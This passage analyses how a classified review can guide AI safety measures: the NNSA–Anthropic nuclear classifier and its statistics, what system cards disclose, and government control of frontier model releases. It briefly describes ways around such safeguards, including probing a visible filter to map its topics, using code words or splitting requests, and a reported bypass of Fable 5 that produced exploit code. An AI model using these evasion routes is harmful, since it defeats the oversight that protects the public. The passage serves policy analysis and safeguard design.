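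A security clearance doesn't give anyone tacit laboratory skill either, though Anthropic found that experts disagree about how large a barrier the lack of this skill is. The company's virology trial could not settle the question because it tested only written protocols. To find out, researchers would need to have people attempt harmless tasks of similar difficulty in a real laboratory, with and without the model. Scientists without clearances can design, run and publish such a study.

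Security clearance would not settle the disagreement among the chemistry experts either. More raters, shared transcripts and a clearer scale would help, and none of these requires secret information. If cleared experts disagreed in the same way, the public might never find out, whereas Anthropic's readers could see that one expert in three had given the model a 0.

A sponsor can therefore keep most of a biological review unclassified. A commercial evaluator or a body such as the UK institute would run a large trial with harmless tasks and record the results for each step, not just the average. A small cleared panel would then compare those steps with what it knows about real programmes. The panel should fix its list of critical steps before seeing the scores, so that it can't choose steps to fit a conclusion it already favours.

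## Turning classified findings into a safeguard a company can run

A company's uncleared engineers need guidance from cleared reviewers to build a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations. The reviewers need to give enough detail for the filter to catch those conversations without flagging large numbers of harmless ones, but not so much that they disclose secrets.

NNSA and Anthropic described one solution on 21 August 2025. NNSA wrote a list of nuclear risk indicators (signs that a conversation concerns weapons development) at a level it could share with Anthropic, which built a classifier from the list. Stronger safeguards were already an aim of the partnership in November 2024, when Marina Favaro, who led Anthropic's national security policy, told Axios that the testing would help developers build them.

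### How the two sides built the classifier

NNSA based the indicators on what its staff learned in a year of red teaming Claude. The list is controlled but unclassified, so the government limits who may receive it, but recipients do not need a clearance. According to Anthropic, NNSA designed the indicators to separate conversations about developing weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations in real time, much as a spam filter labels email.

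Testing a classifier requires conversations whose correct labels are already known. Since classified examples and real users' conversations were off limits, NNSA supplied example prompts that it could share, and Anthropic used them to generate synthetic prompts, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear* reports that there were more than 300.

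Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier in response to NNSA's comments, and the two repeated the process.

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier on an undisclosed percentage of Claude traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. If that share were 10%, chosen at random, the classifier would catch fewer than 10 in every 100 concerning conversations, however accurate it was. But if its misses were independent, it would have about an 86% chance of flagging at least one of 20 such conversations by the same person. Random sampling works much better against persistent users than against someone who needs a single answer.

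Accounts differ on what happens after the classifier flags a conversation. Salem (2025) wrote in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool to flag potential nuclear* that Anthropic would block concerning conversations, whereas the company's announcement describes monitoring. Blocking can stop a dangerous answer from reaching the user, while monitoring only lets the company find the user afterwards and, for example, close the account.

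### What the test figures imply

In the synthetic test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. It labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Anthropic did not publish how many prompts of each kind it used, but these percentages give a good estimate of the proportions. With no false alarms, every error was a missed concerning prompt. These misses were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones, so concerning prompts made up about 73% of the test (0.038 ÷ 0.052).

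If the test had 300 prompts, about 219 were concerning and 81 were benign, and the classifier missed about 11 of the concerning ones. It flagged none of the benign prompts, but 81 are too few to show that false alarms are rare. By the 3/*n* rule, which applies when a test finds no errors, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3.7%. Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The test supports only the weaker claim that the classifier would flag fewer than about 1 in 27 of them, if they resemble the synthetic prompts.

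The detection rate is more precise. With 219 concerning prompts, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the true rate for prompts of this kind is probably between 92% and 98%.

The overall accuracy of 96%, which news reports emphasized, is the least informative of the three figures because it depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. A filter that flagged everything would have been 73% accurate on this test, and one that flagged nothing could be more than 99% accurate on real traffic, where nearly every conversation is harmless.

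The two kinds of error are also easy to confuse. Axios corrected its story after describing the 5.2% as benign conversations that the tool had labelled harmful, when they were harmful conversations that it had labelled benign.

### False alarms when real cases are rare

Even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections if dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that users have one million nuclear-related conversations and 100 of them are concerning. A classifier with Anthropic's detection rate would find about 95 of the 100. The number of false alarms would depend on the false-positive rate:

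| False-positive rate | False alarms | Real detections | Share of flagged conversations that are concerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | About 37,000 | 95 | 0.3% |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 95 | 49% |

The published test is consistent with every row of this table. Anthropic would need about 30,000 benign prompts with no false alarms to show that the rate was below 0.01%.

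False alarms are easier to measure on real traffic. If the classifier flags 500 conversations in a million, its false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.05%, even if every flag is wrong. Anthropic could count these flags without NNSA's help, but it did not include the number in its announcement. Misses are much harder to count, because someone would have to search the unflagged conversations for the few dangerous ones.

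Anthropic reported false alarms after deployment. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. The company acknowledged that real conversations often fall into grey areas that synthetic data do not capture well. Such false alarms tend to come in clusters because a single news event can prompt thousands of similar questions in a week. A company therefore needs enough reviewers for its busiest weeks.

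Anthropic cleared these conversations with a second tool, hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The added context showed that they were harmless discussions of current events.

A second stage can make the workload manageable. In the example with a 1% false-positive rate, suppose it clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real detections. Staff would then read about 190 conversations instead of 10,000, and about 90 of them would be concerning. However, the whole system would catch about 90 of the 100 concerning conversations, down from 95 with the first stage alone. Anthropic did not publish how often its second stage wrongly clears a conversation. Reviewing several conversations together also happens after the user has received the answers, so it suits monitoring better than blocking.

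The company can also reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the classifier flags a conversation, but it will then miss more real cases. Anthropic accepted more false alarms with some of its later safeguards. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that it had deliberately tuned the model's safeguards to be cautious and that benign requests would sometimes trigger them, according to CyberScoop. Accepting more false alarms is easier to defend when they only inconvenience users than when they lead staff to read private conversations or close accounts.

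### What NNSA's agreement on the labels establishes

Because NNSA's experts could compare the prompts with classified knowledge, their agreement is good evidence that the labels on these particular prompts were right.

The classifier's test score is weaker evidence that the prompts covered the right subjects, because Anthropic built the classifier from NNSA's indicators and generated the test from NNSA's examples. If the agency left the same route to a weapon out of both, the classifier could score well and still miss every conversation about that route.

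Repeated testing and adjustment may also have inflated the scores, because a classifier usually does better on prompts its builders have used to improve it than on new ones. According to Axios, Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. The company did not specify whether the published figures came from new prompts.

Anthropic described its synthetic prompts as "clear examples" of harmful and benign exchanges. A careful user could be less clear by using code words or spreading a request over several conversations. The best evidence from outside the synthetic test comes from Anthropic's own red teamers, who tried deliberately concerning prompts on Claude without knowing that the classifier was running. The classifier flagged these prompts, which shows that it works under normal operating conditions. But the red teamers had no reason to disguise their prompts,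 and Anthropic did not report how many they tried or whether the classifier missed any.

A correct label also doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because Claude's answer to a concerning request might be useless. A company may still want to know who is asking, so Heidy Khlaaf's objection that a model can't reveal nuclear secrets it doesn't have is weaker against monitoring.

### What is lost in a shareable list

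Anthropic's engineers may know from an indicator what to look for but not why it matters. If a user approaches the same subject in an unexpected way, the engineers may not realise that the indicator should apply. They would have to ask NNSA, which may be unable to explain.

Indicators may also have to be broader than the danger they represent. Suppose a material has 40 properties that a student might ask about, and weapons designers care about only one of them. Naming that property in an indicator would reveal part of the secret, so the indicator might have to cover all 40, and the classifier would then flag questions about the other 39. Some false alarms would therefore result directly from secrecy, and better engineering could not remove them without more information from NNSA.

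NNSA may leave the most sensitive subjects off the list if it decides that even a broad indicator would reveal too much. The classifier would then be weakest on those subjects, and nobody at the company would know they were missing.

The classifier can leak information about the list. If it visibly blocks conversations, a user could submit thousands of variations and work out which topics trigger it. A foreign weapons programme might find those results useful. Silently monitoring conversations instead of blocking them reveals much less, but the user still receives the answers.

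NNSA could measure how much the list leaves out. Its experts would write a second set of concerning prompts using everything they know, run a copy of the classifier on them in a classified environment, and give Anthropic only the detection rate. If the classifier caught, for example, 95% of the shareable prompts but only 60% of the classified ones, Anthropic would know that the classifier had a serious gap, though not where it was. NNSA could then add broader indicators, or Anthropic could assign cleared engineers to work on the problem. Anthropic's announcement does not mention such a test.

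The list is not meant to cover other nuclear dangers, such as the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of facilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) concludes that inherently harmful information is harder to identify for these dangers than in biology or chemistry. Someone planning a theft might ask about cameras, locks and staff routines, which are much the same at a nuclear site as at a bank. A classifier that looks for signs of weapons development would probably miss such questions.

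An output filter also works only while the developer controls the model. *AI "Born Secret"?*, a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, notes that filtering is extremely difficult for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It also gives a legal reason to filter. If a developer could prevent a model from communicating nuclear secrets, the law might treat only the model's outputs as born secret, not the model itself.

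### Adoption by other developers and status in 2026

Anthropic offered to help other companies build similar classifiers and planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include its main American competitors. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. The software may be easy to copy, but another developer would still need NNSA's permission to use the indicators, a test on its own users' traffic, and NNSA experts' time to check the labels.

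There is no public evidence that another developer has adopted the classifier. In January 2026, five months after Anthropic's announcement, the Frontier Model Forum mentioned keyword-flagging classifiers only as one possible safeguard, alongside removing certain information from models. It reported "substantial uncertainty" about which further measures were needed and which industry should take them. The forum's web page *AI-Nuclear Workstream* lists shared safeguards among the aims of this work but reports no adoption. However, the forum publishes material on this subject only after experts have reviewed it for information that could help an attacker, so a member could be using a similar classifier without the public knowing.

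It is also unclear whether Anthropic still uses its own classifier. The summary of its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists biology and cybersecurity, but not nuclear weapons, as examples of areas where Fable has additional safeguards. These are only examples, so the omission does not show that Anthropic has stopped using the classifier.

Anthropic could still run its existing filter after the federal ban on its technology. Keeping the filter up to date would be harder without NNSA, whose work with the company may have stopped after the ban. NNSA wrote the indicators after testing models that are now at least two generations old. Newer models can work on a task for hours, run software and read large collections of files. The signs of misuse in such work may differ from those in a conversation, and only people with access to the classified knowledge can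 judge whether the indicators still cover them.

NNSA is seeking to do more of this work. The Department of Energy's budget request for 2027 includes money to study how AI tools could undermine the current rules for protecting nuclear information, and to develop "mitigations for any identified threats". The agency had also committed about $7.8 million of its $28.4 million technology investment, according to the Technology Modernization Fund. The fund expects part of the total to help NNSA build and test AI models that could detect nuclear security threats. Neither guarantees that NNSA will keep revising the indicators it gave Anthropic. A company that depends on such indicators should agree with the government on how often cleared experts will review them and what the company will do if the reviews stop.

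## What the public is told and what can be inferred from it

Anthropic's system cards described NNSA's tests of Claude in a single paragraph that gave no results. Anthropic dropped the paragraph in early 2026. Readers can still infer a little from what Anthropic published, when it stopped, and what other documents required it to disclose.

### From the classified record to the system card

Suppose NNSA's experts collect 200 answers from a model, and 4 of them are correct and not public. The classified record would contain those answers, the questions that produced them, and the experts' view of which design problem each helps solve. Someone with the right clearance and a need to know could read the record and dispute it, for example by pointing out that one of the four facts appeared in a conference paper years ago.

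Anthropic would receive much less, because NNSA gives it only "high-level metrics and guidance". For this finding, that might be a figure of 2% and advice to monitor one broad subject. The company could follow the advice, but it could not tell whether the four answers contained four different secrets or the same one, or whether they would help a beginner or only an established weapons programme.

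The company therefore cannot check the finding the way it checks its own tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had several teams write a report on the model's capabilities and a separate team criticise the report. In biology, its staff also studied the model's failures and rewrote their prompts to get better results. Anthropic can do neither with only a percentage. If the other 196 answers were poor because the experts prompted the model badly, Anthropic's engineers would be well placed to notice, but they would not see the classified transcripts.

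Access also varies within Anthropic. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company promises to show at least 200 employees its unredacted Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of all its models every three to six months. All "regular-clearance" staff see a version with minimal redactions. This clearance is a company access level, so it doesn't give them access to Restricted Data.

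The public does not even see the metrics. In the system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that the unpublished results inform its safety measures. That passage refers to NNSA's evaluation of "our AI models" without naming a model or a test date, so it does not establish that NNSA tested Opus 4.5.

The Opus 4.6 card has the same nuclear paragraph, with only "U.S." changed to "US". Anthropic did revise other text. It judged current models "significantly far away" from the CBRN-4 threshold in November 2025, but only "short of" it in February 2026. Readers could not learn from the unchanged nuclear paragraph how the two models differed or how many dangerous answers, if any, NNSA had found.

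The decision to release a model can be more informative. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that NNSA found a serious problem, and that Anthropic would hold the model back in 80% of such cases. A release should then lower the reader's estimate to about 1% (0.01 ÷ 0.96). If Anthropic would hold it back in only 20% of such cases, the estimate should fall to about 4%. This reasoning works only if NNSA reported before the release, which it could not have done for Claude 3 Sonnet because it began testing that model a month after the public had it. A release also doesn't rule out a serious problem that the company believed it had contained with a safeguard.

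### When the passage disappeared

The table of contents in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) lists a section on radiological and nuclear risks. The sections before and after it start on the same page, so it must be short. The cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) contain the full paragraph. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 card, from the same month as the Opus 4.6 card, still has a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among its conclusions.

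The change came with the card for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April. It has a section on "CB evaluations" where earlier cards had "CBRN evaluations", and it has no nuclear heading. Anthropic began this part of the card with a guide for readers of earlier cards, describing the changes as "relatively subtle". It said it had stopped using AI Safety Levels as names for thresholds and would put more emphasis on overall risk. Anthropic did not mention in the guide that the nuclear section was gone, although elsewhere in the card it listed nuclear risks among the things outside groups had tested for.

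Later cards follow the same pattern. In May, Anthropic summarised its assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 under chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and misalignment. The tables of contents in the July card for Claude Opus 5 and the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 list chemical and biological evaluations but no nuclear ones. The separate nuclear section had therefore not returned, though the cards may still mention nuclear risk in passing.

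Two events between the February and April cards could explain the change. On 24 February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced thresholds for chemical and biological weapons only, whereas the previous policy had also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Three days later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

The thresholds changed before the order, so the order cannot have caused that change. It could still have led Anthropic to delete the paragraph, which described a partnership and would have made sense as background under the new policy. Anthropic may have deleted it because the card no longer needed a nuclear section, because NNSA had stopped testing, or because it did not want to describe the partnership during a dispute with the government. The public evidence is consistent with all three explanations.

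### What the policy and the Risk Reports explain

The policy's changelog does not explain the removal. In the entry for version 3.0, Anthropic called the new policy a comprehensive rewrite and linked to a separate summary. The entries for the four later versions do not mention nuclear weapons. The closest reference in the current policy is in its threshold for automated research, which gives "weapons development" as one example of a field in which rapid progress could threaten international security. But Anthropic wrote that, for now, its evaluations for this threshold would cover only research on AI itself.

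Anthropic says it leaves some risks out because its policy concentrates on those it considers most important. The policy also requires each Risk Report to set out the criteria for choosing them. In the first report, published in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it focused on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks" and listed its criteria in an appendix. None of the four risks it chose was nuclear. Such criteria could justify giving nuclear weapons a lower priority, perhaps because the materials are hard to get, but they would not reveal what NNSA had found.

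The August 2026 report also leaves nuclear weapons out of its main categories. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a reader's guide on the forum LessWrong, lists the report's three threat models as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz found it odd that the core threats did not include cyberattacks either.

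A general reluctance to publish bad news does not explain the gap well, because Anthropic has published some. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) took its headline from the same report, in which Anthropic disclosed that the filters had been off for eleven months. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes another admission, that Anthropic was less confident than before in an assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

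Alternatively, the August report may have discussed nuclear testing in a passage that Anthropic redacted. The policy allows redactions to comply with the law, including "national security restrictions", and to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy. Anthropic gives its training methods and the organisations it works with as examples of sensitive details, and those organisations could include NNSA. Since July, the policy has required the company to disclose the existence of each redaction. The company also aims to justify each one briefly, but warns that the justification will often be "very high-level".

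A disclosed redaction can therefore reveal very little. The February report lists an appendix titled only "[Appendix redacted]". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of that report with five passages missing from the public version. Under these rules, a redaction in the August report could concern nuclear testing, a training method or a customer, and the notice does not have to identify which.

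Even a complete explanation of the redactions in a Risk Report would not cover the details of NNSA's findings. NNSA withheld those details from Anthropic, so the company could not include them in the report or mark them as redacted.

### What California law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It explicitly covers nuclear weapons, unlike Anthropic's current policy. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The model must materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

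A large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it made under that framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may redact information where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The retention requirement does not preserve NNSA's classified record, because the company never received it.

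In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic said it meets the California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. When the company introduced that framework in December 2025, it listed nuclear threats among the risks covered. Two months later, it left them out of the thresholds in its voluntary policy. The compliance framework is therefore the first place to look for Anthropic's current approach to nuclear risk.

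In the summary of the September card, Anthropic wrote that it had tested Mythos 5.1 in several areas outlined in both documents. If those tests included a nuclear assessment under the compliance framework, the law requires at least a short public summary, which the company could have published outside the card. If Anthropic did no such assessment of this model, it may have had nothing to summarise, because the law gives developers considerable freedom to choose their tests. The lack of a nuclear section therefore does not prove a violation, but it is a good reason to ask Anthropic whether it did a nuclear assessment.

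The law also excludes risks from information that people can already find in substantially similar form without an AI model. A company may need cleared experts to tell whether a model's answer on a nuclear topic falls under this exclusion. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But state officials would need access to classified information to check most statements about NNSA's findings.

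### What other developers publish

OpenAI published nuclear scores in early 2025 but now offers only a general statement about the limits of unclassified testing. In it, OpenAI at least warns readers not to treat the lack of a finding as reassuring.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one category. If the company reports that a model is below the threshold for that category, the conclusion formally covers nuclear weapons. But a developer could reach that conclusion mainly from biological tests, so readers would still need to know how much of the testing was nuclear.

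Amazon has been more open about its testing methods. Its report on the Nova models shows that a developer can name its nuclear testers and describe the types of tests they ran without publishing any dangerous answers.

### The validity argument in the published text

The table applies the five links of the validity argument to the Opus 4.5 card. "Shown" would mean that the card contains evidence a reader can examine. "Asserted" means that Anthropic stated or implied the point without such evidence.

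| Link | Status | What Anthropic published about nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Asserted | A reference to the government's "domain knowledge", but no list of subjects |
| Scoring | Absent | Nothing about who marked the answers or how |
| Capability | Absent | No model version, number of attempts or description of the tools available |
| Uplift | Absent | No comparison group or results for NNSA's tests |
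| Determination | Asserted | A conclusion that the model is below CBRN-4, supported by biological evidence |

None of the links is shown. The determination is the most misleading of the five because its name covers four kinds of weapon, while Anthropic's published reasons concern biology. A hurried reader could easily mistake it for a nuclear result. The September 2026 card avoids this problem by limiting its weapons determinations to chemical and biological ones, but this leaves readers with no nuclear determination.

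Outsiders also have trouble checking tests that involve no classified information. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, found that several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results could not be reproduced. Some depended on internal testing software or very large computing budgets. But readers know what the company was trying to measure. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* could criticise the human comparison in a biological design exercise because Anthropic had described how it worked. Nobody outside the government review can criticise NNSA's tests as specifically.

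### The case for withholding results

Some secrecy is justified. If the government published a model's perfect score on one subject, a foreign weapons programme would know which of the model's answers to trust. Even a list of the subjects tested, without scores, would reveal what the government considers sensitive.

Overall scores are safer to publish, but a series of them can reveal more than one alone. Suppose NNSA reports 56 correct answers out of 80 for one version of a model and 57 for the next. A foreign programme could question both versions, find the subjects on which their answers differ, and guess that one of those subjects was in the test. One comparison would be a weak clue, but ten might narrow the possibilities considerably. Rounding each score to the nearest 10% would hide this change, since both would appear as 70%.

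Even a brief conclusion can reveal sensitive information. If NNSA published "no serious concern" for four models and then nothing for the fifth, many people would guess that the review had found a problem. The agency can keep a bad result secret only if it also withholds good ones, which is a strong reason not to publish a conclusion with each release.

The case for keeping NNSA's conclusions secret permanently is weaker than the case for delaying their release. NNSA could publish all of them after a fixed period, such as a year, with exceptions for dangers that remain. By then the company might have withdrawn the model or improved its safeguards. A delay would not help if thieves had copied the model's weights, because they could keep using it without any safeguards.

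The US government has published conclusions on comparably sensitive subjects. In 2006, NNSA released a finding by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, on how plutonium ages in the cores of nuclear weapons. The group concluded that most types of core had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years, while the detailed evidence remained classified. In 2021, US intelligence agencies published their conclusions about the origin of COVID-19 with a confidence level for each, but did not reveal their sources. These cases show that the government can sometimes publish a conclusion while keeping the evidence secret, though not that every AI result is safe to publish.

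### Facts that could be published

Facts such as the date of a test and the model version would be the same whatever the experts found, so concern about revealing results does not justify withholding those facts. Anthropic has disclosed that CAISI spent at least two to three days testing Opus 4.5's biological abilities, and has published the detection rate of the nuclear classifier it built with NNSA. Disclosing the number of days NNSA spent on a model seems unlikely to be more dangerous than either disclosure.

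STREAM, a reporting standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, is a useful guide to what else readers need. Under STREAM, a report should explain how a test relates to a threat, how the testers built and graded it, which model version they used, and how they drew out the model's abilities. The report should also describe how the model and any human comparison group performed and how the developer interpreted the results. STREAM covers chemical and biological evaluations, so it does not formally apply to NNSA's work, but the paragraph on Opus 4.5 would fail nearly all of its criteria.

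A nuclear review could not publicly meet the whole standard, because sample questions and detailed grading rules might contain Restricted Data. The table separates that material from facts that would be much less useful to an attacker.

| Fact | Value to readers | Risk if published | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and test dates | Shows whether the review covered the released model | Very low | Publish with the system card |
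| Number of testers and their general fields | Shows the range of expertise | Low, though names could expose staff to foreign intelligence services | Publish without names |
| Days of testing and number of attempts | Shows how much a clean result could prove | Low, since neither reveals which subjects the testers missed | Publish rounded figures |
| Refusals removed, and tools available | Helps readers judge whether the test measured capability | Low | Publish in general terms |
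| Confidence in the test's coverage | Shows how complete the experts think their work was | Low if the rating does not depend on the result | Publish as low, moderate or high |
| Overall conclusion | Supports or contradicts the developer's determination | Could identify a dangerous model | Publish after a fixed delay, with exceptions for continuing dangers |
| Subjects, questions and answers | Would allow a full technical check | Could reveal secrets or confirm dangerous answers | Keep classified |

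The number of attempts is especially important because 3,000 attempts that produce nothing dangerous are much stronger evidence than 60. A foreign programme that learned NNSA had made only 60 would know that the testing was limited, but not where to look for weaknesses in the model. The agency might find the number embarrassing, but that is not a security reason to withhold it.

A confidence rating needs a precise definition. "High confidence" could mean that the experts' test covered the important subjects well, or that the experts are sure the model is safe. Coverage can be good whether or not they found a problem, so a coverage rating reveals much less about what they found. The experts should rate coverage before they see the scores, because a reassuring result might lead them to rate their own test more generously.

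NNSA and the developer could agree on a short statement before testing begins. It might report that six government experts spent 15 working days in May testing the release version of the model with its refusals removed, and made about 900 attempts in a classified environment. It could add that the developer had adopted every measure the experts recommended, which would be true even if they had recommended none. A classification officer would still have to approve the wording.

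Such a statement would show which model the experts had tested and how much work they had done, though readers still could not check the scoring or the uplift. If Anthropic had published one with every system card, readers in April 2026 would have known whether NNSA had tested Mythos Preview.

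## When the threshold itself is secret

Anthropic writes its own thresholds for biological weapons and decides whether a model has crossed them, while government experts test the model or give advice. For hacking, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives both jobs to the National Security Agency (NSA), which is unrelated to NNSA. This is the fullest US example of a cleared body that both sets and applies the standard. The order sets no threshold for nuclear or biological weapons, but a government that wanted one could copy the arrangement and would face many of the same problems.

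### What the order provides

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury Secretary, the NSA director and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It requires them to consult NIST, CAISI's parent body, but does not mention the Department of Energy.

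The NSA director then makes "such a determination", after consulting other officials. The phrase could mean setting the threshold or deciding which models meet it. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes the agency as defining the category, while DiMolfetta wrote that its director decides which systems qualify. Either way, the director has the main say over a test that outsiders cannot see.

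The order explicitly classifies the benchmarking process but not the threshold, which is also classified according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the designation, but it may get an answer with no explanation.

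Developers can also choose to give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", the organisations that get early access. That release can come long before the public one, though some news reports describe the period as 30 days before public release. If a company planned to give partners a model on 1 October and the public on 1 November, the government could get it on 1 September at the earliest. An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days, and Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign.

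The programme is only partly voluntary. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that a company can decline to hand over its model but "can't decline the label". The label may bring benefits, since the order encourages agencies to help hospitals, banks and utilities use covered models for defence. A company that thinks the label is wrong has little recourse, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

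The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. This is weaker than a ban on licensing, because another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June the government placed both under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

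The company traced the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic disputed what this evidence meant. It found that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. At least eight other models, including Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, which its filters blocked as a precaution.

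Anthropic accepted that Fable 5 had given the answers but denied that they provided uplift, meaning more help to an attacker than other available models would give. If the comparison was fair, this is a good argument that this particular bypass did little additional harm. It is less reassuring about the safeguards, because someone who gets past a filter once may do so again and obtain something worse. Anthropic replied that it had designed the safeguards to block a wide margin of harmless requests as well, so that most bypasses would not reach the dangerous ones.

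Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the 18-day restriction is harder to explain. The government may have known something that Anthropic left out or never learned, or it may have overreacted to the Amazon report.

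On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

Anthropic could contest the evidence because it could run the prompts on other companies' models. It could not have done this if NNSA had reported that Claude gave a correct, unpublished detail of weapon design. Anthropic would not have known which answer was dangerous, and even if it had, collecting the same answer from eight other models could have created Restricted Data each time. Only the government could have compared the models' answers. In biology, a developer could usually repeat the test with its own specialists, unless the government's concern rested on intelligence about a particular attacker.

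### Approval that nobody admits to giving

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on an unnamed source, called this the first such request to an American company before a launch. The source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The government was in effect using a rival company's model as the threshold before the official threshold was ready.

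CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released the model on 9 July. A White House official denied that the administration had cleared the release, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted".

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had used different language about Anthropic's model, writing that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. This may be because Fable 5 was under a binding order and GPT-5.6 was not. But a developer that has watched a competitor lose its main product for almost three weeks may not feel free to refuse a government request.

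If officials deny having made a decision, nobody can ask them to justify it. The sponsor of a nuclear or biological review should therefore settle in advance whether the reviewers can delay a release, and under which law. Otherwise, a company may treat the reviewers' advice as an order even though the government calls it a suggestion.

### What followed the August deadline

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Three days later, officials presented the framework to a group of companies that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that uninvited companies did not learn what was in it.

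Most of what the public knows about the unpublished text comes from people who attended or received briefings. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) cites them as saying that a covered model must be closed (the public cannot download its weights), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two terms. "National security risks" could include nuclear and biological weapons, but the order requires a classified test only for cyber capability, so it is unclear how officials would assess a model for anything else.

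Even with a good test, the definition would suit nuclear risk badly. It would stop covering a model that was no longer state of the art, although a correct weapon design from that model would be just as dangerous as before. The definition also excludes open models, which a developer cannot recall once people have downloaded them.

Under the framework, submitted models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and employees would have limited access during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took these employees to be the developer's own staff, who often use a new model internally before its release. Officials also asked for models as close to launch as possible, which leaves little time to fix anything the reviewers find.

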